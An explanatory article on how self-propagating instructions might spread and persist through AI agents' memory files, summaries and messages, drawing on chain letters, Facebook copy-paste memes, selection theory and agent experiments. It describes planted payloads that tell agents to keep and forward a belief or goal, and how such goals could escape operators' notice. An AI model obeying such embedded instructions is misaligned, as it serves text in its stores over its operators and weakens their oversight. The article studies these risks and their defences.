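# Selection for self-propagating instructions in text that AI agents pass on

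## How AI agents pass text on, and why some instructions may outlast others

A self-propagating instruction is text that tells its reader to keep it, copy it or pass it on. Chain letters are a familiar example. Researchers have recently begun to study such text in AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as files, commands and messages. Agents write notes for their own later use, summarize long conversations and send text to one another, so a sentence that one agent writes can reach many others and stay in use long after the original task ends.

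The selection argument is about which of these sentences will last. Agents tend to follow instructions, so if some of the text they handle contains a request to be kept or forwarded, they may delete that text a little less often and copy it a little more often than other text. Over many rounds of copying, it would then make up a growing share of what agents read, even if nobody intended this. The reasoning comes from evolutionary biology, by way of older work on how ideas spread among people. It is unclear how far it applies to real agents, because that depends on how accurately they copy text, how often they exchange it, and how much of their stored text people edit or delete.

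### Agents and the text they keep

A language model continues the text in its context window, the limited span of text it can take into account at one time. The system prompt comes near the top. In it, the operator (the person or company that sets up the agent and controls its files and instructions) states the agent's role and rules. Requests, tool results and the model's own earlier replies come after. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. These normally stay the same while the agent works, so anything the agent learns during that time has to be kept as text.

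Most agents work in sessions. When a session ends, the software clears the context window, and the next session begins with the system prompt and whatever files the software loads or the agent opens. A persistent store is any file or memory that outlasts a session and that an agent reads again later. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used a simplified version of this setup to study how ideas spread among agents. Each agent started with an empty context, acted for a set number of turns, and relied on two files to carry information between sessions. MEMORY.md began empty, and the software placed the contents of SOUL.md in the system prompt. They took the design from OpenClaw, which they describe as one of the most popular programs for running autonomous agents.

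An identity file, such as SOUL.md, is a persistent file that the software loads into the system prompt at every start. OpenClaw's documentation lists SOUL.md with MEMORY.md, AGENTS.md and several other files that the program trims and normally adds to the context window on every turn. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by a university research group, describes a slightly different order. The software supplies AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, and the agent then begins by reading SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and its daily logs because a line in AGENTS.md instructs it to. A stored instruction thus determines what the agent reads next. The guide also mentions a heartbeat, a prompt that wakes the agent about every thirty minutes without a message from a person.

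Text gets from one session to another by four main routes. One is notes that the agent writes to itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this kind of memory as structured note-taking in external storage. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party digest of the company's advice, gives the example of a Claude agent that played Pokémon over thousands of game steps. The agent kept tallies of its objectives and the regions it had explored through repeated resets of its context.

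Agents also pass text on through summaries. When a conversation grows too long for the context window, the software can replace it with a summary and continue. Anthropic calls this compaction. A sentence survives compaction only if the summarizing model includes it.

Agents also send each other messages. An agent that hands part of a job to a subagent writes instructions for it. The subagent works in a clean context window and returns only a condensed result. Several agents may also read and write the same files. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, six agents worked on a coding project in a shared workspace, where any of them could open files the others had created.

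These routes differ in how much they preserve. A saved file comes back word for word, while an agent writes a summary or a new message in its own words. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured both kinds of route in simulations where some agents' memories had taken in a planted belief and an instruction to spread it. The memories of 1,473 such agents kept the belief and the instruction with almost no loss for up to 15 time steps. New texts by the same agents preserved less. The instruction appeared in 68% of them, counting paraphrases, and verbatim in 55%. Results also varied by model, with two models repeating the belief in 83 to 86% of their new texts and two others about half as often.

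### The selection argument, step by step

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, stated Darwin's theory as three principles: individuals in a population differ from one another, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population evolves. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. It applies widely because Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open and named cultural inheritance as one that would suffice. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, treats the summary as a conditional statement. The argument about agents is also conditional. If the text in persistent stores meets the three conditions, it will evolve.

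Applied to notes, it goes like this.

1. Notes vary. Agents write a great many of them, and each rewording produces a new variant. Some variants happen to contain a line to the effect that the next summary should include the note.
2. Notes inherit. A copy resembles the text it came from, closely if the agent copied a file and loosely if it paraphrased.
3. Notes reproduce at different rates. Hosts (the agents or people that hold a text and may pass it on) keep some notes longer than others and forward some more often, and part of the difference comes from the wording.
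4. Wording that makes hosts keep or forward a note therefore becomes more common over time.
5. Language models learn in training to follow instructions, so a request to be kept or forwarded is a likely example of such wording.

The first three steps restate Lewontin's conditions, and the fourth follows from them. The fifth is a claim about how language models behave, and it could be false. An agent may ignore the request or treat it as a sign of tampering. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-propagating ideas, placed in the system prompt, made agents almost immune to payloads that had spread well without it. (A payload is the full text that hosts pass on, including the self-propagating instruction and whatever else comes with it.)

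The idea that culture might evolve in this way long predates language models. In *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) coined the word "meme" for a unit of cultural transmission, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. He named three qualities that make a replicator successful: longevity (how long a copy lasts), fecundity (how many further copies it produces) and copying fidelity (how much survives each copying). He thought fecundity mattered far more than the lifespan of any single copy, though he credited the long survival of Jewish religious law to the permanence of written records.

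Dawkins also warned that talk of "selfish" genes or memes is only a figure of speech. Saying that genes try to increase their numbers means that the genes we find tend to be those whose effects have increased their numbers. A note in an agent's memory has no more purpose than a gene does, but it affects the agent that reads it, and some of those effects lead to more copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes two roles of a replicator, making copies of itself and influencing its own survival through its effects on the world. A note affects the world only through the agent's behavior.

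There is now experimental evidence that selection can act on the text that steers language models. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of twenty agents for 25 rounds of arithmetic problems. All the agents used the same Claude model and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent earned money for answering, and a new agent replaced any whose balance fell below zero. The new agent's prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. One market fined agents for wrong answers, while another ignored errors and charged for each token (a word or piece of a word) of output. The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan for their market.

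In the market that fined errors, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for length, output fell from 309 tokens per answer to 160 and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although none of that market's rules concerned accuracy. Length and accuracy are linked because language models calculate better when they write out their working. In eight of ten runs of this market, every prompt in the final population descended from a single founder. The experiment bears on steps 1 to 4 of the argument but doesn't test step 5, because the experimenters' program alone copied and removed the prompts, and containing a request gave a prompt no advantage.

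Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which the program removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, a change that was not statistically significant over ten runs. Still, they could not rule out that the rewording model tends to produce more elaborate prompts regardless of what the market rewards. Any claim that selection has made some text common needs such a control, since models may converge on a text merely because they tend to produce it, an effect called attraction.

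Guttenberg and Rosa (2021) ran an earlier experiment with much simpler programs in *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*. They placed small neural networks on a 32 by 32 grid, where each network received short coded messages from its 24 neighbors, picked one to attend to and sent out a message of its own. Networks whose messages drew attention were more likely to reproduce, with mutations, into neighboring sites. Within about a thousand steps, some messages existed in more than 40 copies at once, and between 16 and 43 different messages reached that level in each of three runs. When reproduction no longer depended on attention, three runs produced only one such message in total. The messages neither helped nor harmed the networks' performance on a separate walking task, which suggests that a message can spread without being useful to its hosts.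 The parallel with language-model agents is loose, because the messages in this experiment shaped the networks by favoring those that were good at copying, while a note in a memory file doesn't change the model's weights.

### Why text stays in a store

Finding the same sentence in a thousand agents' files does not show that the sentence caused its own spread. Apart from a request for copying, there are at least three possible explanations: people may have put it there, the agents may have found it useful, or the software may reproduce it automatically. The last two need to be carefully distinguished from the selection argument.

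Memory systems exist to keep useful text. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) describes Anchor, which tests each lesson an agent draws from its experience before storing it. Anchor replays the decision that the lesson came from, with and without the lesson in context, and compares the agent's choices. One filter looked only at the size of the lesson's effect. Another also checked whether the lesson shifted the agent's choice in a direction that suited the original success or failure. The second filter raised success on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text environment, by 28.6% compared with the first, and stored 41% fewer entries than a system that kept everything.

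Selection there is designed to favor text that helps with the task. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a store which keeps only what improves performance will gradually lose its safety-critical entries, since a rule against a risky shortcut seldom speeds up a task. Entries planted by an attacker can survive if they help, so harmful text can persist because it is useful, even if it contains no request.

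Software also copies text regardless of its content. A SOUL.md file enters the system prompt at every start, so an agent that wakes every half hour loads it 48 times a day. Counting those loads as reproductive success would be a mistake, because they would happen whatever the file contained. Papadopoulos and colleagues make the same distinction in earlier work on self-replicating prompts, some of which spread through shared databases that store incoming text verbatim. In those cases the architecture did the copying, and no agent had to take up the content.

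Text can also persist because it asks to be preserved, and the agent complies when it might otherwise have dropped it. This effect can be hard to separate from other causes of persistence. A payload may contain a useful tip as well as a request, and once an agent has obeyed a request to write the payload into its identity file, the software reloads it from then on. One can test whether the request matters by removing it, leaving the rest of the text alone, and seeing whether agents keep and forward the text any less.

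### The arithmetic of spread

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new hosts that one host produces. A payload spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For a note that agents hold in memory and sometimes pass on, R follows from k, the number of encounters an agent has with other agents in a session; t, the chance that an encounter ends with the other agent holding the note and set to spread it (the infection rate); and d, the chance in each session that the host loses the note, whether by summary, overwriting or deletion.

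A host produces k × t new hosts per session on average. It keeps the note for 1/d sessions on average, because something that has a one-in-ten chance of disappearing each session lasts ten sessions in the long run. Multiplying the two gives

R = k × t / d

Dawkins's qualities each correspond to part of this formula. Longevity is 1/d, fecundity is k × t, and copying fidelity is included in t, which counts only new hosts whose copy still works.

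Suppose an agent encounters an ordinary note twice per session, with a 2% chance of passing it on each time and a 10% chance of losing it per session. Then R = 2 × 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.4, and the note dies out. If the note includes a request to be kept, and this lowers the chance of loss to 4%, R rises to 2 × 0.02 / 0.04 = 1.0, and the number of copies stays roughly constant. If it also includes a request to be forwarded, and this raises the chance of transmission to 5%, R rises to 2 × 0.05 / 0.04 = 2.5. These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves and don't describe any real system.

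| Note | k | t | d | Average sessions kept | R | Hosts after 50 sessions, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.4 | about 5 |
| Request to be kept | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 25 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Requests to be kept and forwarded | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 25 | 2.5 | about 1,840 |

The last column, calculated from the same figures, shows the factor by which the number of hosts changes each session. This factor is 1 + k × t − d, which is 0.94 for the ordinary note, 1.00 for the note with a request to be kept and 1.06 for the one with both requests. The request that produces this gap is weak, since the note still isn't passed on in nineteen encounters out of twenty.

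Papadopoulos and colleagues give an equivalent rule of thumb, that the payload tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that an encounter infects the other agent. In the example, t is 0.05, so the threshold is 20 encounters, and a host that keeps the note for 25 sessions has 50.

R also depends on factors other than a note's wording. If agents had five encounters per session instead of two, the ordinary note would reach R = 1.0 with no request in it, so network designers can make text spread by connecting agents more densely. An operator whose reviews raise d from 0.04 to 0.14 lowers the R of the most contagious of the three notes to about 0.7. Reviewing, editing and deleting stores in this way is called curation, and it is the main objection to the selection argument.

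R is an average, so a note can also die out by chance. With R at 2.5, a note that starts from a single host still disappears about 38% of the time, because the only agent that holds it may lose it before passing it on. The formula applies to the early stage of spread, when nearly every agent that a host meets is new to the note. Later, hosts increasingly meet agents that already have it.

### What else the argument needs

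Writers on evolution disagree about whether selection requires limited space. Dawkins thought that memes compete for time and attention in human brains, and compared this with users having to ration storage on a shared computer. Lewontin denied that scarcity is essential. In his example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the one that divides faster makes up a growing share of the population even though neither deprives the other of anything. Either case could apply to the notes that agents store. If a memory file can grow without limit, a note containing a request can spread without displacing other notes, and the only harm is clutter. If software trims files to a maximum size, or a summary has room for only a few points, keeping one item means dropping another. Since context windows are finite, some competition of this kind seems unavoidable, though it may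 be mild.

Selection also takes many generations. Suppose that at the start, one host holds the note with both requests for every 99 that hold the ordinary note. At the invented rates above, the proportions reverse after about 77 sessions. If each wake-up counts as a session, that takes a day and a half for an agent that wakes every half hour. For an agent that runs once a day, it takes eleven weeks, during which an operator may well have reinstalled the agent or cleared its memory. The market experiment reached its result in 25 rounds partly because turnover was fast, with about two of the twenty agents replaced per round in the market that charged for length.

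Dawkins admitted to being "on shaky ground" about how accurately memes are copied. People rarely repeat an idea in the words in which they heard it, and he granted that memes, unlike genes, seem subject to constant mutation and blending. His answer was that the meme is whatever the different versions have in common. For agents, accuracy can be expressed as f, the fraction of new hosts whose copy still contains the request. The request then has a reproduction number of R × f, so if R is 2.5, it keeps spreading as long as f is above 0.4. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports 68% for instructions in newly written texts, which would give the request a reproduction number of 1.7, though that figure comes from planted payloads and particular models. If R were 1.2, the same loss would reduce the request's reproduction number to about 0.8, and it would die out.

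Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, put selection and rewording into a single equation for phrases and instructions that circulate among people and language models:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄) + Σ_j M_ij x_j − x_i Σ_j M_ji

Here x_i is how common variant i is, f_i is its fitness (how readily hosts transmit it; a different quantity from the fraction f above), f̄ is the average fitness of all variants, and M_ij is the rate at which hosts turn variant j into variant i. The term with f_i and f̄ describes selection, which makes variants with above-average fitness more common. The sums describe hosts rewording other variants into variant i and variant i into others. A variant can become common without a fitness advantage if hosts keep turning other texts into it, which is attraction in this model. A fit variant can also vanish if hosts keep rewording it into something else.

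Papadopoulos and colleagues passed payloads with an ideological content along chains of agents whose contexts were wiped between sessions. In some chains the ideology faded with each hop (a passage from one host to the next), as each agent retold it in its own words and blended it with the default contents of its identity file. The infection rate did not fall, however, and agents kept passing something on after the original ideology had faded. This is suggestive because it is what one would expect if the self-propagating part of a payload is under selection and the rest is merely carried along. The evidence is weaker than it looks. The experimenters had bred the payloads with an evolutionary algorithm, in which a language model reworded them and the versions that spread best went on to the next round. They also deliberately counted an agent as infected whether or not the original ideology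 was still there. Where a payload did keep its content intact, the breeding procedure had often arrived at instructions to copy part of it verbatim.

### Why it matters to arguments about AI risk

Most worries about AI systems with harmful aims assume that the aim comes either from the model's training or from a person who gives it harmful instructions. The selection argument adds the store as a possible source. If a memory file tells agents to pursue some goal and also leads them to preserve and forward that instruction, the goal can pass from one agent to another even though no developer trained it, no operator chose it and no agent worked it out. The goal could also outlast the model, because if a company replaces an agent's model but keeps its files, the new model will read the old notes. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in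 LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call an agent's memory heritable when it is durable enough to reload, influential enough to shape behavior, and portable enough to affect future agents, sessions or versions of the system.

An instruction's content need not have anything to do with why it spreads. In the market experiment, accuracy fell because it was tied to length, and a harmful aim could similarly become common because it sat in the same payload as an effective request. Solé and colleagues go further and argue that memes which language models copy quickly and with few resources are no longer closely tied to human interests, as they had to be when they could survive only in human minds and institutions, though this is a conjecture about the long run. Pilgrim and colleagues observe that the debate has mostly gone on without experiments. They cite both Dan Hendrycks, who is among those warning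 of uncontrolled AI evolution, and Boudry and Friederich, whose work leaves open how serious or near the threat is.

Papadopoulos and colleagues think that self-propagating ideas could arise without anyone designing them, but they produced theirs with an evolutionary algorithm and found that harmful payloads were harder to spread than benign ones. They concluded that the present risk is real but limited. An aim stored in a text file is also much easier to remove than one in a model's weights, because a person can open the file, read the line and delete it. But someone has to look for it, and in a system with thousands of agents and many more notes, it may be unclear whose job that is.

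### Four questions for the cases

The evidence on whether anything like this has happened comes from letters, experiments, attacks, open networks of agents, and conversations between people and chatbots. The same four questions apply to each.

1. *Did hosts copy the text because of its content?* A text may be common because software reproduces it, because models tend to write it anyway, or because an attacker sends it to everyone. The selection argument needs hosts that respond to the words. The best evidence is a comparison between a text with its request and the same text without it.

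2. *Did variants compete?* One text that spreads widely is an epidemic. Selection requires at least two versions with different rates of survival or copying, so that one gains at the other's expense. A record of many versions over time can show this, and so can an experiment in which several start out together. A single screenshot of a popular text cannot.

3. *Did copying stay accurate?* If each host rewrites what it receives, an advantage in wording may be gone after a few hops. The useful measurements are how much of the text survives each hop and, in particular, whether the self-propagating instruction survives better than the rest.

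4. *Was anyone removing it?* Cuadros and colleagues distinguish four regimes for an agent's shared memory. In ungoverned persistence, candidate memories enter storage with no deliberate evaluation. In a constitutional or hybrid regime people write the principles and software enforces them. Automatic selection leaves the decision to tests or metrics, and in human-ratified selection a person or a governance process approves what stays. They report from their own system that three false but plausible entries sat in an automatic memory file, before they had set rules for it, until a later audit found them. They give no rate, since nobody had counted all the entries, and a false note is a different thing from a self-propagating one. Still, the episode illustrates how much depends on whether anyone reads the file. A text that persisted where nobody was deleting anything has passed a much easier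 test than one that persisted under review.

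## Chain letters and copied posts: selection among texts that people forward

For over a thousand years, people have been copying texts that contain instructions to copy them, so chain letters provide the longest record of the effects of such instructions. Readers can easily see which words a copyist changed by comparing two versions of a letter, and which versions lasted by examining a large collection.

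### How paper chain letters changed

*Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998) traces the history of chain letters using more than 900 dated texts. Letters that claimed to come from God had circulated in Europe for centuries before shorter, more secular "luck" letters appeared in the United States after 1900. These promised good luck to readers who sent out copies and bad luck to those who didn't. From around 1905, English-language letters also set a quota of copies and a deadline. Twelve types of luck letter dominated American circulation one after another during the twentieth century.

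Some changes to chain letters were deliberate and others were accidents. In the 1970s someone put two letters on one page, including a South American letter about a lottery winner, and the combination soon displaced competing letters. In 1979 someone added a postscript ending in "It Works" to one of these combined letters. Within a few years its descendants had replaced the millions of similar letters that lacked the postscript. VanArsdale attributes another successful change to a copying error that turned a request for 5 copies within 24 hours into a request for 24 copies.

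He explains these takeovers with simple arithmetic. If a letter asks for 20 copies and only five readers in a hundred comply, every 100 letters received lead to 100 new ones, and circulation stays steady. If a new version persuades one more reader in a hundred, 100 letters lead to 120, and R rises from 1 to 1.2. With a week between one receipt and the next, the new version doubles in just under four weeks, and 20 copies would become about 26 million in 18 months. The old version meanwhile shrinks, because people who have just sent out one chain letter tend to throw the next one away.

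The archive is good evidence that some versions replaced others, but weaker evidence about why. VanArsdale relied on letters that people had saved, sold or sent to newspapers, which is far from a random sample. Every descendant of the "It Works" letter also inherited the rest of its text, so the letter's takeover does not by itself show which words caused it. VanArsdale uses the term "riders" for features that spread this way without prompting anyone to copy the letter.

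### A family tree of 33 letters

Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, tried to work out the descent of chain letters from their wording alone. They had 33 versions of one letter, collected between 1980 and 1995, nearly all of them faded photocopies of typescripts. They inferred that people had photocopied each letter for several generations until it became too faint to read, and that someone then retyped it, introducing new errors. The 33 letters had 15 titles and 25 names for the supposed original author.

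They first tried a standard method from genetics, which lines up matching passages in order. Two letters with rearranged sentences confused it, and it also grouped three short letters together because short texts have fewer places to differ. They therefore measured how much information two letters shared by using a file compression program, which saves space by finding repetition. If two letters have text in common, compressing them together produces a smaller file than compressing each one separately and adding the sizes. The relatedness of letters A and B is

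r(A, B) = [C(A) + C(B) − C(AB)] / C(AB)

where C is the compressed size and AB is the two letters joined. Unrelated letters score 0 and identical ones score 1. If each letter compresses to 1,000 bytes and the pair compresses to 1,250, for example, r is 750 / 1,250 = 0.6. Software then turned the scores for all pairs into a tree, and the researchers placed its root near one of the oldest dated letters.

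Letters that shared a distinctive feature were almost always on the same branch of the tree. In the older letters a General Welch "lost his life", while in later ones a Gene Welch "lost his wife", and the next phrase changed from "his death" to "her death" to match. One letter had features from two separate branches, which suggests that someone had two letters at hand while writing a third. The tree derives a title about kissing from a title about love, but VanArsdale disputes this because his larger collection suggests that people added the two titles separately to nearly identical untitled letters. The texts are on Bennett, Li and Ma's *Chain Letters Home Page* (1999).

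Unfamiliar names in the letters changed most, the misfortunes of people who broke the chain changed somewhat, and the parts a letter needed to keep circulating did not change at all. Bennett and colleagues compare these unchanged parts to the active sites of enzymes, which hardly mutate because most changes there would stop the enzyme from working. The selection argument would predict the same stability in a self-propagating instruction. However, a letter that had lost its request would have stopped circulating and been unlikely to reach the collection. The 33 collected letters therefore show that few letters without a request got far, but not how often retypers dropped it.

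### The "St Jude" letter

One branch of the tree is named after St Jude. In *The 'St Jude' mind virus*, a letter to *Nature*, Goodenough and Dawkins (1994) described the St Jude chain letter in the language of infection. Dawkins explains the general idea in a separate essay, *Mind Viruses*, which does not discuss the St Jude letter. A virus needs surroundings that copy information accurately and obey the instructions in it. Cells do both for DNA, and computers do both for programs. Human brains do both less reliably, but Dawkins thinks they copy about as faithfully as an RNA virus does and obey often enough for a parasitic text to spread.

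A chain letter usually gives reasons to comply with its request. Douglas Hofstadter wrote about "viral sentences" in a magazine column, and his readers sent in examples. According to *The Power of the Meme Meme*, these ranged from a bare request for copying, through requests with a threat or a promise attached, to full chain letters. The saint's name may have contributed much less to copying than the threats and promises did. In Bennett and colleagues' tree of chain letters, the name appeared together with a change in a sum of money, from $70,000 to $470,000, and neither feature occurs outside that branch. Both could have spread only because the letters containing them were copied for other reasons.

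### Copied posts on Facebook

The record of paper chain letters contains only those that happened to survive. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) uses a nearly complete record of posts copied on Facebook. It covers anonymized status updates from April 2009 to October 2011, in which thousands of "memes" (here, posts that people copied from one another) appeared more than 460 million times. Facebook had just raised the length limit on updates, which left room for both a message and a request to copy it. There was no share button yet, so users had to copy a post's text and paste it into an update of their own, and they could edit it along the way.

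The researchers collected updates containing English words such as "copy", "paste" and "repost", then removed punctuation and capitalization. They counted each distinct text that remained as a variant. They split each variant into overlapping runs of four words and grouped variants that shared enough runs into the same meme. This gave 4,087 memes, each with at least one variant that had 100 or more copies.

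To find where a post came from, the researchers picked the earlier post of the same meme by the user's friends that was closest in wording, using the time elapsed to break ties. A post counted as a copy if a friend had already posted exactly the same text, and as a mutation otherwise. Because the method always picks the closest text, it is more likely to underestimate change than to exaggerate it.

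The mutation rate, μ, is the proportion of copies that introduce an edit. It was 0.11 for a post declaring that nobody should die because they cannot afford health care, and one wording of this post had more than 470,000 copies. Only a handful of memes had rates above 0.5, and these were typically games that asked readers to add something of their own, such as a child's birth weight. Mutation rates stayed constant over time and had no overall effect on how many copies a meme had. Most edits were made near the beginning or end of the text. On average, a run of four words from the middle of a meme's most popular variant appeared in 70.2% of its other variants, compared with 59.3% for the first four words and 50.3% for the last four. Many of the posts ended with the request to copy, which put it in the part most likely to be changed.

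A few variants of each meme had enormous numbers of copies, while most had very few. This looks like the result of selection, but Adamic and colleagues showed that a process without any selection produces much the same pattern. In the Yule process, every existing copy is equally likely to be copied next, and each new copy has a probability μ of being a new variant. Variants that appear early have more time to multiply, so some become very common by chance. When μ is small, the model predicts

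G ≈ (1 − μ) / (1 + μ)

where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if all variants are equally popular and close to 1 if one variant has nearly all the copies. For μ = 0.11 this gives about 0.80. Across 876 memes that spread mainly between friends, the correlation between G and μ was −0.97, and most memes lay close to the model's predictions. The researchers concluded that most variants were neutral, meaning that their wording neither helped nor hindered them. A text's popularity is therefore poor evidence that its wording made people copy it.

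### Which wordings people copied more

Adamic and colleagues also looked for exceptions. For each run of four words, they compared the average popularity of a meme's variants that contained it with the average for those that did not. They kept runs that appeared in between 5% and 95% of a meme's variants. Among the runs that occurred in at least 20 memes, they listed those with the largest advantages, some of which are below.

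| Phrase | Average copies with the phrase, relative to variants without it | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| "see how many people" | 2.85 | 25 |
| "paste if you agree" | 2.84 | 25 |
| "please post this as" | 2.59 | 23 |
| "to copy and paste" | 2.04 | 27 |
| "if you love your" | 2.00 | 21 |
| "status for at least" | 1.99 | 29 |
| "post if you agree" | 1.79 | 67 |

Explicit requests to copy were among the phrases with an advantage. The four most widespread phrases, each found in more than 200 memes, were all parts of such requests and had ratios above 1.4. But nearly every post in the data contained a request of some kind, because the researchers had used such requests to find the posts. The ratios therefore compare one way of asking with another and cannot show how a post would have done without its request.

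Some posts in the study dared readers to copy them by predicting that most wouldn't but that a small, admirable minority would. In 144 memes, at least one variant matched the pattern "won't [...] will". These variants averaged 10.98 copies, 56% more than the overall average of 7.05. In 102 of the 144 memes, the person who introduced the dare had already used it in another meme or had a friend who had. People seem to have carried the wording from one post to another, much as the letter writer had combined two branches of the chain letter.

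The ratios in the table don't adjust for age, and under the Yule process older variants tend to have more copies. If a meme began with a certain phrase and some users later cut it, the shortened variants would be rarer simply because they were younger. This is less of a problem for dares that someone added to an existing post, since the variants with the dare were then the younger ones. But people may have added dares to posts that were already doing well. Overall, the study gives reasonable evidence that wording had some effect and that chance accounted for most of the differences in popularity.

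The health-care post also changed to suit different audiences. The original spread mostly among liberals, variants attacking the health-care reform appealed to conservatives, and jokes about people who couldn't afford beer spread across the political spectrum. Of the 61,979 users who posted a variant that was not about health care, 93% had a friend who had posted a health-care variant. Seeing the serious version apparently made people more likely to pass on a parody.

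### What carries over to AI agents

For agents, saving a file is like photocopying a letter, and summarizing is like retyping one, which is how most new variants arise. Agents' notes compete for space much as letters compete for attention. But agents seem to reword much more than Facebook users did. In the simulations of planted beliefs, little more than half of the agents' new texts kept the instruction verbatim, whereas 89% of the copies of the health-care post reproduced the whole post exactly.

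Agents are also closer than people to the surroundings that Dawkins described, because they copy more accurately and follow instructions more readily. According to Scientific American's *Share This*, chain letters suit social media because passing them on takes so little effort. An agent with a messaging tool can forward text with even less effort.

Agents can also pass texts on faster than people copied chain letters. One luck letter in VanArsdale's collection carried 72 dates of receipt, on average seven days apart. He estimates that luck letters went through more than four thousand generations of copying. An agent that starts a session every half hour runs four thousand sessions in twelve weeks, though only sessions in which it passes a text on count as generations.

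The comparison is least reliable on memory. People tire of chain letters, and this immunity limits spread. Adamic and colleagues found that someone who had posted one variant of a meme was unlikely to post another, and repeat posts made up only 4.36% of the total for the health-care post. If people meet at random and R starts at 1.2, a letter's spread stops growing once about one person in six has had it, and then declines. An agent with no record of earlier copies can take up the same text again. In the same simple model, the text would settle at about one host in six at any given time instead of dying out.

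A steady supply of new readers matters because people tire of chain letters. In a message to a folklore mailing list, VanArsdale (1995) predicted that paper luck letters would disappear from the United States within a few years, because people were going online and meeting chain letters there first. The last one he collected was from 2008. A text passed between agents does not run out of new readers, since every session that starts with an empty context is a new reader unless a persistent store holds some trace of the text. Where people do the forwarding, as with chatbot personas that users spread, they can still tire of the text.

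People also recognize chain letters and make fun of them. A parody was circulating as early as 1888, and most adults today can identify the genre from a line or two. Language models' training data presumably includes many chain letters, but an agent that recognizes one may still follow it. Many agents run on the same model, so a wording that works on one may work on thousands, whereas the health-care post had to change to reach people with different politics. Uniformity can also help an operator, because one effective warning in a shared system prompt reaches every agent that loads it.

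## Text that repeats itself when language models read their own output

People wrote and forwarded every chain letter, but text can also start to repeat with no person involved if a language model keeps receiving its own output as its next input. *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models* (Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, 2024) reports early experiments with such loops on small models at LMU Munich. The design came from artificial life, the study of lifelike behavior in computer programs. Researchers there had repeatedly applied random programs to one another and found that self-copying programs took over.

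### The monologue and the soup

In the simplest setup, the monologue, a model replies to a text, then to its own reply, and so on, reading only the latest text each time. The software cut texts off at 1,000 tokens and changed the random seed at every step, so the same input could lead to different outputs. Stenzel and colleagues used Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion weights, TinyDolphin with 1.1 billion and Mistral with 7 billion.

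One study defines a self-replicating prompt as a text that causes the model receiving it to produce a similar text. Its test for such prompts was whether a text came back four times at a fixed interval. At an interval of one, the model repeats itself at every step, and at an interval of two, it alternates between two texts. Qwen met this criterion after a median of 13 steps and TinyDolphin after 21, with 15 seeds each. Mistral took 191 steps on average. It often came close to meeting the criterion before a new seed changed its wording.

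Some repetition is bound to happen when a language model keeps reading its own output. Without randomness, a model that reads only its last output must eventually repeat itself if each output is limited to 1,000 tokens, because there are finitely many texts of that length or shorter. With randomness, suppose a model reading a certain text reproduces it exactly with probability q. The chance of four repeats in a row is q⁴, which is 66% if q is 0.9 and 6% if q is 0.5. The output keeps changing until the model produces a text with a high q, which it then repeats for a while. Such a text need not contain a request, as long as it is the model's most likely reply to that same text.

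The examples Stenzel and colleagues print, which they call cherry-picked, fit this explanation. TinyDolphin started from random letters and numbers, replied that it didn't understand, and within seven steps was generating thanks for its own willingness to help. Qwen kept generating requests for more details about a task that nobody had set. Mistral started from a question about whether AI would take over the world, and after 120 steps it was still generating agreement with its own previous text about ethical collaboration. It kept swapping words such as "essential" and "vital", so its texts matched only in meaning.

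The soup holds several prompts at once. At each step the software picks a prompt and a model at random, gives the model that prompt with one or more others as context, and overwrites the prompt with the model's reply. In a soup of five prompts with TinyDolphin and Qwen, the texts converged on offers of help and advice about a balanced lifestyle. They never became quite identical, because TinyDolphin began every reply with a space, while Qwen removed the space at the end and added a line break.

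When Mistral, Qwen and TinyDolphin all worked on prompts in several languages, the soup soon contained only English. Mistral answered in the language of the prompt and Qwen kept to English and Chinese, but TinyDolphin answered everything in English. Another soup began with passages from the Declaration of Human Rights and ended with the models analyzing a faulty piece of CSS, the code that styles web pages.

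Stenzel and colleagues conclude that some texts establish themselves "by urging other agents to repeat them", but none of their examples contains such a request. The examples consist of offers of help, agreement with the previous speaker and corrections to code. The researchers also did not compare a text that contained a request for repetition with one that did not. The monologue could not have shown competition between texts, because only one text exists at a time.

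### Attraction

The soup could have become English-only without any text being good at getting itself copied, because one model turned other languages into English and no model turned English into anything else. This counts as attraction in the equation of Solé and colleagues.

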